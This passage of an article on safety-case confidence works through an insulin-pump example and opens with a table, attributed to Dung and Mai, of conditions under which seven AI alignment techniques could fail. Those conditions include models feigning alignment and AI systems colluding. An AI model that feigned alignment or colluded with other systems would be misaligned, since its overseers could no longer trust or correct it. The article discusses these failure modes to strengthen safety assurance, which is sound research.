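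Three of the seven techniques train a model with feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI's judgements based on written principles, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a difficult task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger one.

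In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique could fail under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
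| Models pretend to be aligned from early in development | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no* |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no* |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

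RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Dangerous generalisation could defeat six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, whose only shared weakness is dangerous generalisation, though they say whether debate works in practice is an open question.

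The table is a starting point for research and cannot support a numerical claim about safety. Dung and Mai filled it in by reasoning from the literature and describe the analysis as exploratory. They do not claim that either list is complete, and left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could add useful layers. The table also includes no probabilities, so two techniques that share one likely condition could fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones.

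Some entries are also doubtful because they conflict with the paper's text. The asterisks mark two "no" entries for iterated amplification, although the text says that the AIs working on different parts of a task may deceive people or collude. For Scientist AI, the text treats advanced capabilities as a condition for failure, but the table marks the answer as unclear. A safety case that used this table would need to resolve such conflicts and add evidence for each "no", because a "no" mostly means that Dung and Mai saw no particular reason to expect failure.

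### Removing or justifying a shared deficit

Once developers have found a shared deficit, they can add different evidence, stop one of the lines from depending on the doubtful item, or justify the item directly. The earlier example of two lines, with a 5% chance that an error in the design document defeats both, allows a comparison:

| Response | Chance that every line fails |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.3% |
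| Add a third line that also depends on the document | 5.0% |
| Add an independent third line with a 10% chance of failure | 0.5% |
| Stop one of the original lines from depending on the document | 0.5% |
| Check the document, reducing the chance of an error from 5% to 1% | 1.3% |

For the pump, the testers could stop depending on the document by taking their expected results from the dose limits that clinicians originally set. They may be able to compare their existing test results with these new expected results, without running new tests. Unlike the other responses, checking the document itself protects every part of the safety argument that uses it. I would do both, since the check could miss something.

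Adding a third line of argument is worthwhile if its evidence is different from that of the other two, for instance if doctors closely monitor a small group of patients and measure how much insulin each one receives. But the 0.5% in the table is a best case because it assumes complete independence. In *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, Littlewood (2000) warns that claims that different software versions fail independently are not believable. Evidence must also meet the conditions for compensation before it can make up for a weakness elsewhere.

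Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that developers might deliberately choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together. Developers may know the weaknesses of one argument well enough to build a second that avoids them. Each argument would then probably have to rely on weaker assumptions, and so need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

The developers cannot remove everything that the lines share. If the testers and the programmers' document both rely on the clinicians' figures, a mistake in those figures can still defeat both lines. All the lines also share the claim itself, including its definition of a dangerously large dose. The developers have to justify these shared elements directly, because any other line of argument for the same claim would also depend on them. They should also update the table after each change, since a new source of evidence may bring a new shared deficit.

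### Shared deficits that nobody has listed

A table can only contain deficits that somebody has thought of, and a shared misunderstanding is especially hard to notice because the people filling in the table may have it too. This objection is serious, especially when the lines look strongest. Suppose two lines each have a 10% chance of failure. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If an unlisted shared deficit accounts for one percentage point of each line's 10%, that chance rises to about 1.8%. If each line has only a 1% chance of failure, the chance that both fail is 0.01% under independence, but an unlisted shared deficit with a probability of 0.1% raises it to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as much.

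Even a large, competitive community can share mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world repeated one another's experiments and reviewed one another's work, but were still overconfident about the accuracy of their results. Engineers working for the same company under the same deadline should not expect to do better.

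Developers can reduce the problem by asking people from outside the project to do step 5, and by choosing lines of argument that differ in as many ways as possible, including ways unrelated to any known deficit. If they know the main line's weakness, a simple second line aimed at it may be enough. Otherwise, broad differences in people, data and methods give them a better chance of avoiding a problem they have not thought of.

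None of this proves that the lines are independent. An empty row means only that nobody found a connection there, so the developers should not multiply the failure probabilities just because no row has more than one mark. Unless they can give positive reasons for a limit on the dependence, they should claim only the confidence of the stronger line, judged in light of all the evidence.

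## Choosing which assertions to justify

Tracing an assertion back to its sources and writing a confidence argument for it both take time. In a large safety case, developers cannot do both for every assertion, so they have to decide which ones to leave without a confidence argument.

### The cost of justifying everything

The extract from the insulin pump's safety argument has ten claim points, and justifying them with the 2011 patterns takes 51 claims. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) gives counts for six complete published cases, which contain an average of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. They include cases for a ventilator and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

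If each item of evidence supports its own claim, these averages suggest that evidence supports about 110 claims and smaller claims support the other 34, which makes about 34 inferences. The counts leave out context, but the pump extract has seven pieces of context for eleven claims. At that rate, 144 claims would have about 92 pieces of context.

| Type of assertion | Number | Claims needed for each | Total claims |
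|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 34 | 3 | 102 |
| Evidence | 110 | 6 | 660 |
| Context | 92 | 6 | 552 |
| All | 236 | | 1,314 |

The patterns also require an argument about each assurance deficit. If every list of deficits contained just one, the total would rise to about 2,200 claims, to support a safety argument that contains 144. At two hours per assertion, the work would take one person about twelve weeks. That may be too low, since Diemert and Weber estimate that just assigning confidence levels to a case of this size takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They assume five minutes to assess an item of evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine, and they did not time anyone.

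A reviewer who received 2,200 claims would also have trouble finding the twenty that matter. Hawkins and colleagues separated the confidence argument from the safety argument because safety cases had become too bulky to review. Justifying every assertion would make the confidence argument bulky too.

Developers can save some of this work by reusing arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend that experts develop and assess common methods separately, as "theories". A safety case that relies on a method then has to show only that the method is suitable and that the developers applied it properly. If 60 of the 110 items of evidence come from one test laboratory, a single argument about the laboratory's procedures could replace 60 arguments about trustworthiness, but a mistake in it would affect all 60 items.

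### Two rules for choosing

Hawkins and colleagues would begin with the assertions behind the most significant arguments of risk reduction. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group repeats this rule in its 2021 guidance, but a few pages earlier it gives priority to assertions that are critical, unusual or hard to demonstrate. The guidance does not explain what to do when the two rules disagree, as they can for the pump:

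| Assertion | Rule based on risk reduction | Criteria from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests show that the dose limiter works | Near the top | Critical, but familiar and easy to show |
| The list of credible hazards is complete | No clear place, because a list reduces no risk | Critical and hard to show |
| A new computer model of skin shows that the casing causes no rash | Near the bottom, if rashes are mild | Unusual and hard to show |

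The 2021 criteria give the better answer for the hazard list, because every other part of the argument depends on that list. The older rule seems better for the skin model. An unusual method deserves suspicion, but the developers have more urgent work if the worst outcome is a mild rash.

"Hard to demonstrate" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an assertion could easily be false, which is a reason to examine it soon, or that good evidence for it is expensive, which is a reason to start with assertions that are cheaper to support. Developers need to estimate doubt and cost separately to tell which applies.

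The developers also have to distinguish writing down a justification from investigating further. The dose limiter may already have excellent evidence, so more tests would add little, but a regulator still needs to see why the existing tests are good enough. If the developers spend an hour writing down their existing reasons, they can remove a reader's doubt even though their own confidence stays the same. The rest of this section is mostly about investigation, which costs more.

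### Ranking the pump's assertions

A team could combine these considerations in five steps:

1. List the assertions, and group any that the same work would settle.
2. Estimate the doubt about each, its effect on the top claim, and the cost of justifying it.
3. Rank them.
4. Choose as many as the available time allows.
5. Record which assertions were left out and why.

One simple way to do the ranking is with a score:

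```
score = (doubt now − doubt after the work) × effect / cost
```

The effect is how much doubt about the top claim would rise if the assertion were false. It is 0 if the top claim would be unaffected and 1 if it would certainly fail. The doubt after the work is the doubt that would remain if the developers fixed whatever problems they found. The gain is the score before dividing by cost. This score is an illustration, not an established method, and the inputs in the table are invented.

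| Work on the pump | Doubt now → after | Effect | Gain | Days | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify "commanded" and "uncommanded" (S3, A6, A7) | 8% → 2% | 0.4 | 0.024 | 3 | 0.0080 |
| Review the hazard list (A2) | 5% → 1% | 0.8 | 0.032 | 5 | 0.0064 |
| Check the list of delivery modes (A5) | 2% → 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0050 |
| Justify arguing over hazards (S1) | 1% → 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.0040 |
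| Look for other causes of low blood sugar (S2) | 10% → 4% | 0.3 | 0.018 | 5 | 0.0036 |
| Review "adequately safe" and "routine use" (A4) | 3% → 1% | 0.3 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.0030 |
| Survey patients and places of use (A3) | 6% → 3% | 0.4 | 0.012 | 5 | 0.0024 |
| Check the design document (A1) | 5% → 1% | 0.1 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.0020 |

The hazard list and the design document are equally doubtful at first, and reviewing either one reduces that doubt by the same amount. But reviewing the hazard list adds eight times as much confidence in the top claim, because a missing hazard would probably make that claim false, while tests of the pump would expose most errors in the design document.

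All the work would take 24 days. With ten days, the developers could do the first four items, which provide about 62% of the total gain. The biggest doubt in the table, about other causes of low blood sugar, is not among them because it has a fairly small effect and takes a week to investigate.

Working down the list does not always give the best selection. With six days, the developers would clarify the definitions, skip the hazard list review because too little time remained, and do the two one-day items, for a gain of 0.033. Reviewing the hazard list and the delivery modes instead would gain 0.037. Comparing a few complete plans is therefore worthwhile.

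*Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) addresses a similar selection problem for software changes. Given the claims that a change must satisfy, its method searches for a low-cost set of evidence to support them. If each item of evidence supports its claims independently, this is the weighted set cover problem, which has had good approximate solutions for decades. But the method takes as inputs the claims and the judgement of which evidence applies to them, and these are the difficult part for the pump.

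### How compensation and shared assumptions change the order

The design document is last in the table only because the pump tests compensate for its possible errors. Suppose 60% of errors in the document would make the pump unsafe if nobody caught them, and the tests catch five out of six of those. The effect is then 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. If the testers took their expected results from the same document, the tests would catch none of the dangerous errors, and the effect would be 0.6.

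Checking the document would then gain 0.024, or 0.012 per day, which moves it from last place to first. With ten days, the developers should now check the document, clarify the definitions and review the hazard list. They no longer have time for the delivery modes or the argument over hazards.

The developers only need to know whether the effect is above about 0.23. If it is, checking the document is a better use of two days than the two items it replaces. Even if only half of the expected results came from the document, the effect would be 0.35. Asking the testers where they got their figures would take minutes and could settle the matter.

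Evidence also becomes more important when it compensates for weaknesses elsewhere, because a faulty dose meter would bring back every doubt that the tests had offset. The assertion that the meter is accurate should therefore move up the list of assertions to justify each time someone uses the tests to compensate for another gap.

Shared assumptions have an even larger effect. Suppose a claim has two alternative lines of argument, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. If an assumption used in only one line is false, the other line still holds 90% of the time, so the assumption's effect on the claim is about 0.1. If both lines use the assumption, both fail when it is false, so its effect is 1. Reducing the doubt about the assumption from 5% to 1% raises confidence in the claim by 0.004 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

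Developers cannot know an assertion's effect until they have looked for compensation and shared deficits, and they don't have time to look everywhere. A practical solution is to rank the assertions roughly, then examine those whose low rank depends on other evidence. If that evidence is not independent, developers revise their estimate of the assertion's effect and rank again. Assertions that rank low because they hardly matter to safety can stay there.

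### A published score for ranking doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a scheme for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. Defeaters that challenge a reasoning step come before all others, followed by those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument. A score determines the order of the rest:

```
score = (probability + impact) / effort
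```

The probability is the chance that the defeater is right. The impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the developers refuted the defeater. The effort is a relative estimate between 0 and 1. Each input has a weight, which the example sets to 1.

The example concerns a claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyber attack and take its model offline within seven days. One defeater is that earlier attacks, made without AI, went unnoticed for many weeks. The other is that staff have ignored the shutdown protocol because decision-makers were under pressure to keep the system online. The figures are hypothetical.

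| | Attacks go unnoticed | Staff delay the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate the unnoticed attacks first. But the score hardly depends on impact. Even if refuting that defeater added nothing to confidence, it would still score 1.25 and rank first. The researchers note that the impact figures are about a tenth the size of the probabilities and recommend testing how much the choice of weights affects the result.

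Prioritizing the most probable defeaters makes sense if the aim is to find out quickly whether the case will fail. If people are already using the system, it could also shorten their exposure to a risk. In the pump table, the aim is instead to gain as much confidence as possible in a limited time.

The consequences of a low score also differ. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve every defeater or consciously accept it as a residual doubt, so its ranking only determines the order of the work. When Hawkins and colleagues rank assertions, the ones at the bottom may never get an argument. An error in their ranking is more serious because developers may never return to correct it.

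The scheme assumes that defeaters are independent, but the researchers list ways this can fail. One investigation may provide evidence about two defeaters, or a change made in response to one defeater may make another irrelevant. In a simple case of dependence, the pump table combines the definitions of "commanded" and "uncommanded" into one item because the second depends on the first.

### Sensitivity and the value of information

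Other researchers have developed more formal ways to estimate parts of the score. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) propose a sensitivity analysis for safety arguments. It varies the confidence in one element at a time, holding the others fixed, and records how much confidence in the main claim changes. A tornado graph shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

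If two fully relevant alternative lines of argument have confidence *b* and *c*, their combined confidence is *b* + *c* − *bc*. When *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.75, the result is 0.875. Varying *b* from 0 to 1 moves the result between 0.75 and 1, while varying *c* moves it between 0.5 and 1. On a bar graph of these ranges, the stronger line has the longer bar because losing it would leave only the weaker one. The graph helps estimate how much each line affects the combined confidence, but it does not show how likely either line is to be wrong or how much effort it would take to check.

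Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision would improve with more evidence. It compares the expected loss from the best decision now with the expected loss from the best decision after the new evidence arrives. The value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, is an upper limit on the value of any real investigation.

Suppose an overlooked hazard in the pump would cause harm equivalent to a cost of 100 units, and a monitoring service costing 4 units would prevent it. If there is a 5% chance that the hazard exists, the manufacturer should buy the service, because 4 is less than the expected harm of 5. If the manufacturer knew for certain whether the hazard existed, it would buy the service only in the 5% of cases that need it, at an average cost of 0.2. Finding out is therefore worth up to 3.8 units.

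| Chance that the hazard exists | Best choice without more information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do without the service | 0.96 |
| 5% | Buy the service | 3.8 |
| 50% | Buy the service | 2.0 |

The score used for the pump would give the 50% doubt top priority if the work removed all the doubt and everything else were equal. But in this example, investigating the 50% doubt is worth less than investigating the 5% doubt. When the doubt is 50%, the manufacturer already has a good reason to buy the service and would probably do so anyway. The information is most valuable when the two choices cost about the same.

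*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) found the same pattern when it used this analysis to decide how thoroughly to verify a model for a safety-critical application. Among several kinds of damage, perfect verification was most valuable for lack of penetration, a weld defect. The available strategies had similar expected costs for that defect, so a small change in how much engineers trusted the model could change which strategy was best.

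*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes VERACITY, a method that divides testing effort between a system's components, adjusting how much to test each one as results come in. The paper compares it with uniform testing in 30 randomly generated scenarios for an online shop, at three levels of confidence. VERACITY saved the most where testing was expensive. It saved little in some scenarios because a roughly equal split of tests was close to the best plan. Similarly, ranking assertions in detail is unlikely to be worth the effort when their doubt, effect and cost are about the same.

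These results concern a model and software components, and neither study ranked the assertions in a safety argument. They support the general idea of putting effort where it can change a decision, but they don't show that developers can estimate the inputs well enough to do this for a confidence argument.

### Graded assurance

Many industries decide how much evidence to require before anyone examines individual assertions. They give each system or component an integrity level, based on the risk if it fails, and a standard prescribes more rigorous work at higher levels. ISO 26262 does this for electronics in cars, and DO-178C does it for aircraft software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, DO-178C Level A is considered suitable where the probability of failure must be about one in a billion, and Level D where one in a thousand is enough.

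The levels also change the structure of the argument. At Levels A to C, developers write high-level requirements for what the software should do, then more detailed low-level requirements. They check the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, and the code against the low-level ones. At Level D, they check the code directly against the high-level requirements.

The case for Level D has fewer assertions, but it isn't necessarily easier to believe. Suppose developers are 90% confident in the single step from code to high-level requirements, but would be 97% confident in each of two smaller steps. If the steps are independent, the longer argument gives about 94% confidence. Developers who merge steps to shorten their list of assertions may therefore make the remaining ones harder to justify.

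Bloomfield and Rushby want developers of less critical systems to be able to trade effort for confidence in this way, by comparing the effort each version of an argument takes with the confidence it provides. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), they call the available ways of calculating confidence "fairly weak" and say they are mainly useful for adjusting effort to risk. The calculated figures may be too low, but comparing them can still be useful if the same method makes them too low for every version. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for arguments that have already passed a check for soundness, so developers who need less assurance still can't leave out a necessary premise.

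Integrity levels and rankings work well together. A level can require thorough work on the dose limiter and much less on the screen's brightness control, and a ranking can then identify the most important assertions about the limiter. The assertion that each component was classified correctly belongs near the top of any ranking, because the levels depend on it. If the limiter received a low level by mistake, all the evidence for it would be insufficient, even if the developers had followed the standard exactly.

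*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that developers of frontier AI have no equivalent standard, so they have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. It may be clear that the most critical systems need the maximum effort, so an estimate of confidence is more useful for deciding when to stop work on less critical ones.

### Assertions that nobody doubts

People who rank assertions based on their current doubts will overlook a false belief they all share. If the developers have no doubt about an assertion, its score is zero no matter how large its effect. Suppose they had put the doubt about the hazard list in the pump table at 0.5% instead of 5%, and expected a review to reduce it to 0.1%. The gain per day would fall from 0.0064 to 0.00064 and the review would drop from second place to last, so overconfident developers would be the least likely to discover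 their mistake.

Some false beliefs are never listed. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for assumptions that people rely on without noticing, and they regard these as a significant source of error. For the pump, one such assumption might be that patients can read the numbers on its screen.

One response is to justify every completeness claim, whatever its score. A completeness claim is a claim that a list, such as the pump's hazard list or its list of delivery modes, leaves nothing out. An item missing from such a list has no branch in the safety argument, so it can't appear later in the ranking. In the revised ten-day plan, this rule would restore the check of the delivery modes and add an eleventh day. It would not help with an assumption that isn't about a list, such as the one about the screen.

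Someone from outside the team can also rank the assertions without seeing the developers' estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends involving outsiders in the search for defeaters. Large disagreements are the most useful results. If the outsider puts the doubt about the hazard list at 10% and the developers put it at 0.5%, both sides should find out why before they average the figures or choose one. Outsiders from the same industry may share its assumptions, so for some parts of the pump's argument a nurse or a patient could be a better choice than another safety engineer.

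Developers can also check a random sample of the assertions they chose not to justify. This is a good way to discover that the selection was generally poor, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous omission. Suppose they justify 60 of the 236 assertions in an average case and then examine 20 of the other 176. If 18 of the 176 have serious problems, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one does, the chance of finding it is about 11%.

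The sample also tests the estimates of doubt. If the developers thought that each of the 20 assertions had a 1% chance of being false, and two turn out to be false, their estimates are probably far too low. If the estimates were accurate and the assertions independent, two or more would be false less than 2% of the time. The team should revise its estimates for the whole case, including those for the assertions it did not sample.

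Developers who use all three responses could still miss a false belief shared by their whole field. Ranking assertions by effect alone gives some further protection and takes almost no extra work once the table exists. For the pump, this ranking puts the hazard list and the argument over hazards first, even if nobody doubts either.

### Recording what was left out

Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to be careful about what they omit, but they do not say what this involves. At a minimum, developers should record each omitted assertion and the reason for omitting it, so that reviewers can tell deliberate omissions from oversights. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar demand about residual risks.

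In the revised plan with eleven days, the pump's developers leave out four assertions. Their record could look like this:

| Omitted assertion | Reason | Doubt it leaves about the top claim | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing over hazards is enough (S1) | Safety engineers widely accept this strategy | 0.8% | Two tolerable risks can occur together |
| Preventing excess insulin deals with hypoglycaemia (S2) | Five days of work would gain less than the other items | 3.0% | Patients have low blood sugar after correct doses |
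| The details of patients and places of use are accurate (A3) | A survey would take five days | 2.4% | Doctors prescribe the pump to a new group |
| The definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" fit (A4) | The earlier pump used the same definitions | 0.9% | A hospital starts using the pump |

The third column is the present doubt multiplied by the effect. Together, the four assertions leave about 7% doubt in the top claim. The assertions that the developers did justify leave only about 2.7%. Each omission had a reasonable explanation, but together the omissions account for most of the remaining doubt. A reviewer who saw only the completed confidence arguments would not know this.

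The record therefore also helps developers decide whether they allowed enough time. A ranking can show that S2 should come after the hazard list, but a 3% doubt about whether the pump is adequately safe may be intolerable wherever it ranks. If so, the developers need another five days or a change to the pump.

A recorded reason can become outdated, just as the grade of a deficit can. For example, if a later version of the pump uses a different definition of routine use, the reason for omitting A4 no longer applies. If the developers omitted an assertion because tests compensated for it, the entry should name those tests.

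## Calculating confidence in the whole argument

Adding up the remaining doubts about the pump's assertions, both justified and omitted, gives just under 10% doubt that the pump is adequately safe. Several research groups have proposed different ways to calculate this total, and the choice of method can change the answer more than the evidence does. A regulator therefore can't decide the whole case just by comparing the total with a set limit, such as 5%.

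### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Suppose a claim needs two premises, A and B. The chance that both are true is the chance that A is true, multiplied by the chance that B is true if A is. When the truth of A makes no difference to B, this becomes a simple product:

```
P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true)
           = P(A) × P(B)                  if A and B are independent
```

The other simple rule starts from the ways to be wrong. Both premises are true unless at least one is false. Adding the two doubts gives at least the chance of that, because the sum counts any case in which both are false twice:

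```
P(A and B) = 1 − P(A is false or B is false)
           ≥ 1 − [P(A is false) + P(B is false)]
```

This holds whatever the dependence between A and B, and it is exact if they are never false together. Both rules extend to any number of premises. For the earlier example of ten assertions at 95% each, adding the doubts gives 50% confidence in the whole argument, compared with about 60% from multiplying. If the ten were always true or false together, the confidence would be 95%. Developers who know nothing about the dependence can therefore say only that it lies between 50% and 95%.

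Both rules calculate the chance that every premise is true, but the claim may still be true if a premise is false. In the table that ranked work on the pump, the initial doubts add up to 40%, so confidence that every assertion holds could be as low as 60%. But most of those assertions could be false without making the pump unsafe. Multiplying each doubt by its effect on the top claim and adding the results gives a doubt of only about 16% in that claim.

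In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, although both were part of their earlier method. They object that the results are very low for large arguments and depend little on how the argument is structured. For example, multiplying the confidence in 100 necessary items of evidence, each at 99%, gives about 37%, whether the argument has two levels or ten.

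### Seven components of an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried both rules on a small part of its cyber-misuse case, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the claim at the top of this fragment, each component needed about 99.3%. The calculation is short if every component has the same confidence, *c*:

```
multiplying:         c^7 = 0.95,           so c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927
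adding the doubts:   7 × (1 − c) = 0.05,   so c = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929
```

The rules almost agree here because the doubts are so small, but they differ more when confidence is low. The claim about taking the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack depends on monitoring that detects the attack within a day, an updated safety case within five days, and a shutdown within one more day. The researchers' illustrative confidence levels for these were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22%, while the doubts add up to 115%, which leaves no confidence.

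A whole case would require much higher confidence in each component. With 110 necessary items of evidence, the average in the six published cases counted earlier, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.95% confidence in each item, even if every inference were certain.

The researchers expect that developers would find even 99.3% very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events. If the true figure for each of the seven components were 98% instead, multiplying them would give only about 87% overall, so whoever supplies the estimates has to distinguish 98% from 99.3% reliably.

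To obtain such estimates, the researchers propose a variation of the Delphi method in which language models replace all the experts. In a conventional Delphi study, experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates over several rounds. The researchers argue that using language models makes the estimates reproducible and could make the reasoning behind them more transparent than it often is in human judgements.

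Reproducibility would help an outside reviewer check how a developer arrived at 98%, but the figure could still be wrong. Language models trained on much of the same text may also share mistakes, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers recommend investigating the procedure further, and they still think credible estimates are very difficult to obtain.

They also point out that their result concerns one kind of argument structure, in which the claims are independent and all necessary. Several diverse arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence. Developers could also include a probability in the claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support, but "the chance of harm above a stated amount is no more than 1%" might deserve more confidence because it is a weaker claim. They leave open whether any realistic method can justify the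 confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

A confidence level of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is no evidence. The difference matters for assurance deficits, which may or may not hide counter-evidence. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Lee and colleagues, 2012) uses belief functions, which distinguish these two cases. Each part of the argument gets one number for sufficiency and another for insufficiency, and the uncertainty is 1 minus their sum.

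In one example, a fault tree analysis and a set of test results both support the claim that a hazard occurs less than once in a million. A fault tree shows which combinations of faults could cause the hazard.

| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Test results | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The combination works by multiplying each number for one item by each number for the other. Some of the products are contradictory, because one item is sufficient and the other insufficient. The method discards these and scales up the rest:

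```
contradictory:    0.7×0.2 + 0.1×0.5            = 0.19
remaining:        1 − 0.19                     = 0.81

sufficient:      (0.7×0.5 + 0.7×0.3 + 0.2×0.5) / 0.81 ≈ 0.815
insufficient:    (0.1×0.2 + 0.1×0.3 + 0.2×0.2) / 0.81 ≈ 0.111
uncertain:       (0.2×0.3) / 0.81                     ≈ 0.074
```

Discarding the contradictions can give a strange result when evidence conflicts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, add to this example an operating history showing that the hazard has occurred far too often. They give it a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.9. The formula discards about 74% of the combined weight as contradictory. The combined insufficiency rises to 0.660, as it should, but uncertainty falls from 0.074 to 0.014. A reader who looked only at the uncertainty would think that the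 developers now understood the hazard better, when their analysis and tests contradict what happened in use.

Subjective logic also uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and it can derive them from counts. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply it to software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The usual formulas divide the hits, the misses and the number 2 by the total of all three:

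| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,334 found, 106 missed | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 23 found, 1 missed | 0.885 | 0.038 | 0.077 |

The second row is invented for comparison. The software finds about 96% of the cones in both rows, but the smaller test leaves far more uncertainty. The formulas don't account for whether the test images resemble real roads, so Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty for the quality of the data, again using judgement to decide how much.

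Their main contribution is a way to update confidence while the software is running. A monitor checks whether the software misses too large a share of the cones within a certain distance. Confidence in the performance claim rises gradually while there are no violations, and a violation immediately turns some belief into disbelief. They chose this rule because it responds quickly to danger, and they acknowledge that it departs from standard Bayesian updating. The resulting figure is therefore more like an alarm level than an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

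*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* extends subjective logic to every link in an argument. Each inference gets its own opinion, which could come from the confidence argument at its claim point. In the paper's example, even complete belief in all the evidence gives a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because each inference has an uncertainty of 0.05. Developers who saw that result would have reason to examine their reasoning instead of buying more tests.

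The calculation for combining several sources of support assumes that they are independent. According to the paper, real arguments often violate this assumption, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. If the developers mistakenly treat a copy of the small cone test as a second, independent test, the counts double to 46 found and 2 missed, and uncertainty falls from 0.077 to 0.04 even though the developers have learned nothing new. The method has another operation for dependent sources, but someone has to notice the dependence and choose that operation.

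### Refusing to average

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, label every claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. Developers may call a basic claim true or false only if their knowledge is strong. Strong knowledge requires consistent evidence, an active search for counter-evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source and a sound method. If the knowledge is weaker, developers can treat the claim as an assumption, provided somebody can enforce it, or detect when it stops holding and respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

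A step in the argument then gives its conclusion the value of its premises only if the justification for the step is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the premises are. The conclusion is uncertain rather than false because a bad reason for a claim doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

The team's example is a tool that finds cracks in photographs. The developers' top claim is that it does as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. They have strong evidence that it finds as many cracks as experts do in the same photographs. But nobody has established whether experts find more cracks in person than in photographs. More tests on photographs cannot settle that question, so the top claim stays uncertain.

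An average could easily hide a lack of knowledge. Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a probability by treating complete ignorance as 50%, but they advise against this because the result would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. If the premises were 95% likely to be true and the developers had no idea whether the justification held, the converted rule would give about 73%, which looks like a moderately good argument.

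This approach prevents one kind of false compensation but ignores how small doubts accumulate. If a claim needs 110 premises and the developers call each one true at 99% confidence, they must also call the claim true, even though the chance that all the premises hold is only about 33% if they are independent. The method's only guidance for choosing between several uncertain claims is to refine the argument until none remain. The team has not yet tested the method on real cases.

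### Trying to break the published methods

Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, and his NASA colleague Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence. Six used belief functions or related methods, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the example published for each technique. They then changed a few inputs so that the sensible answer was obvious. They kept the original weights and rules wherever possible, so that a defender could not easily say they had misused the technique. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. Two of the others had no reproducible worked example and the third had an unsuitable one, so these three did not pass the test either.

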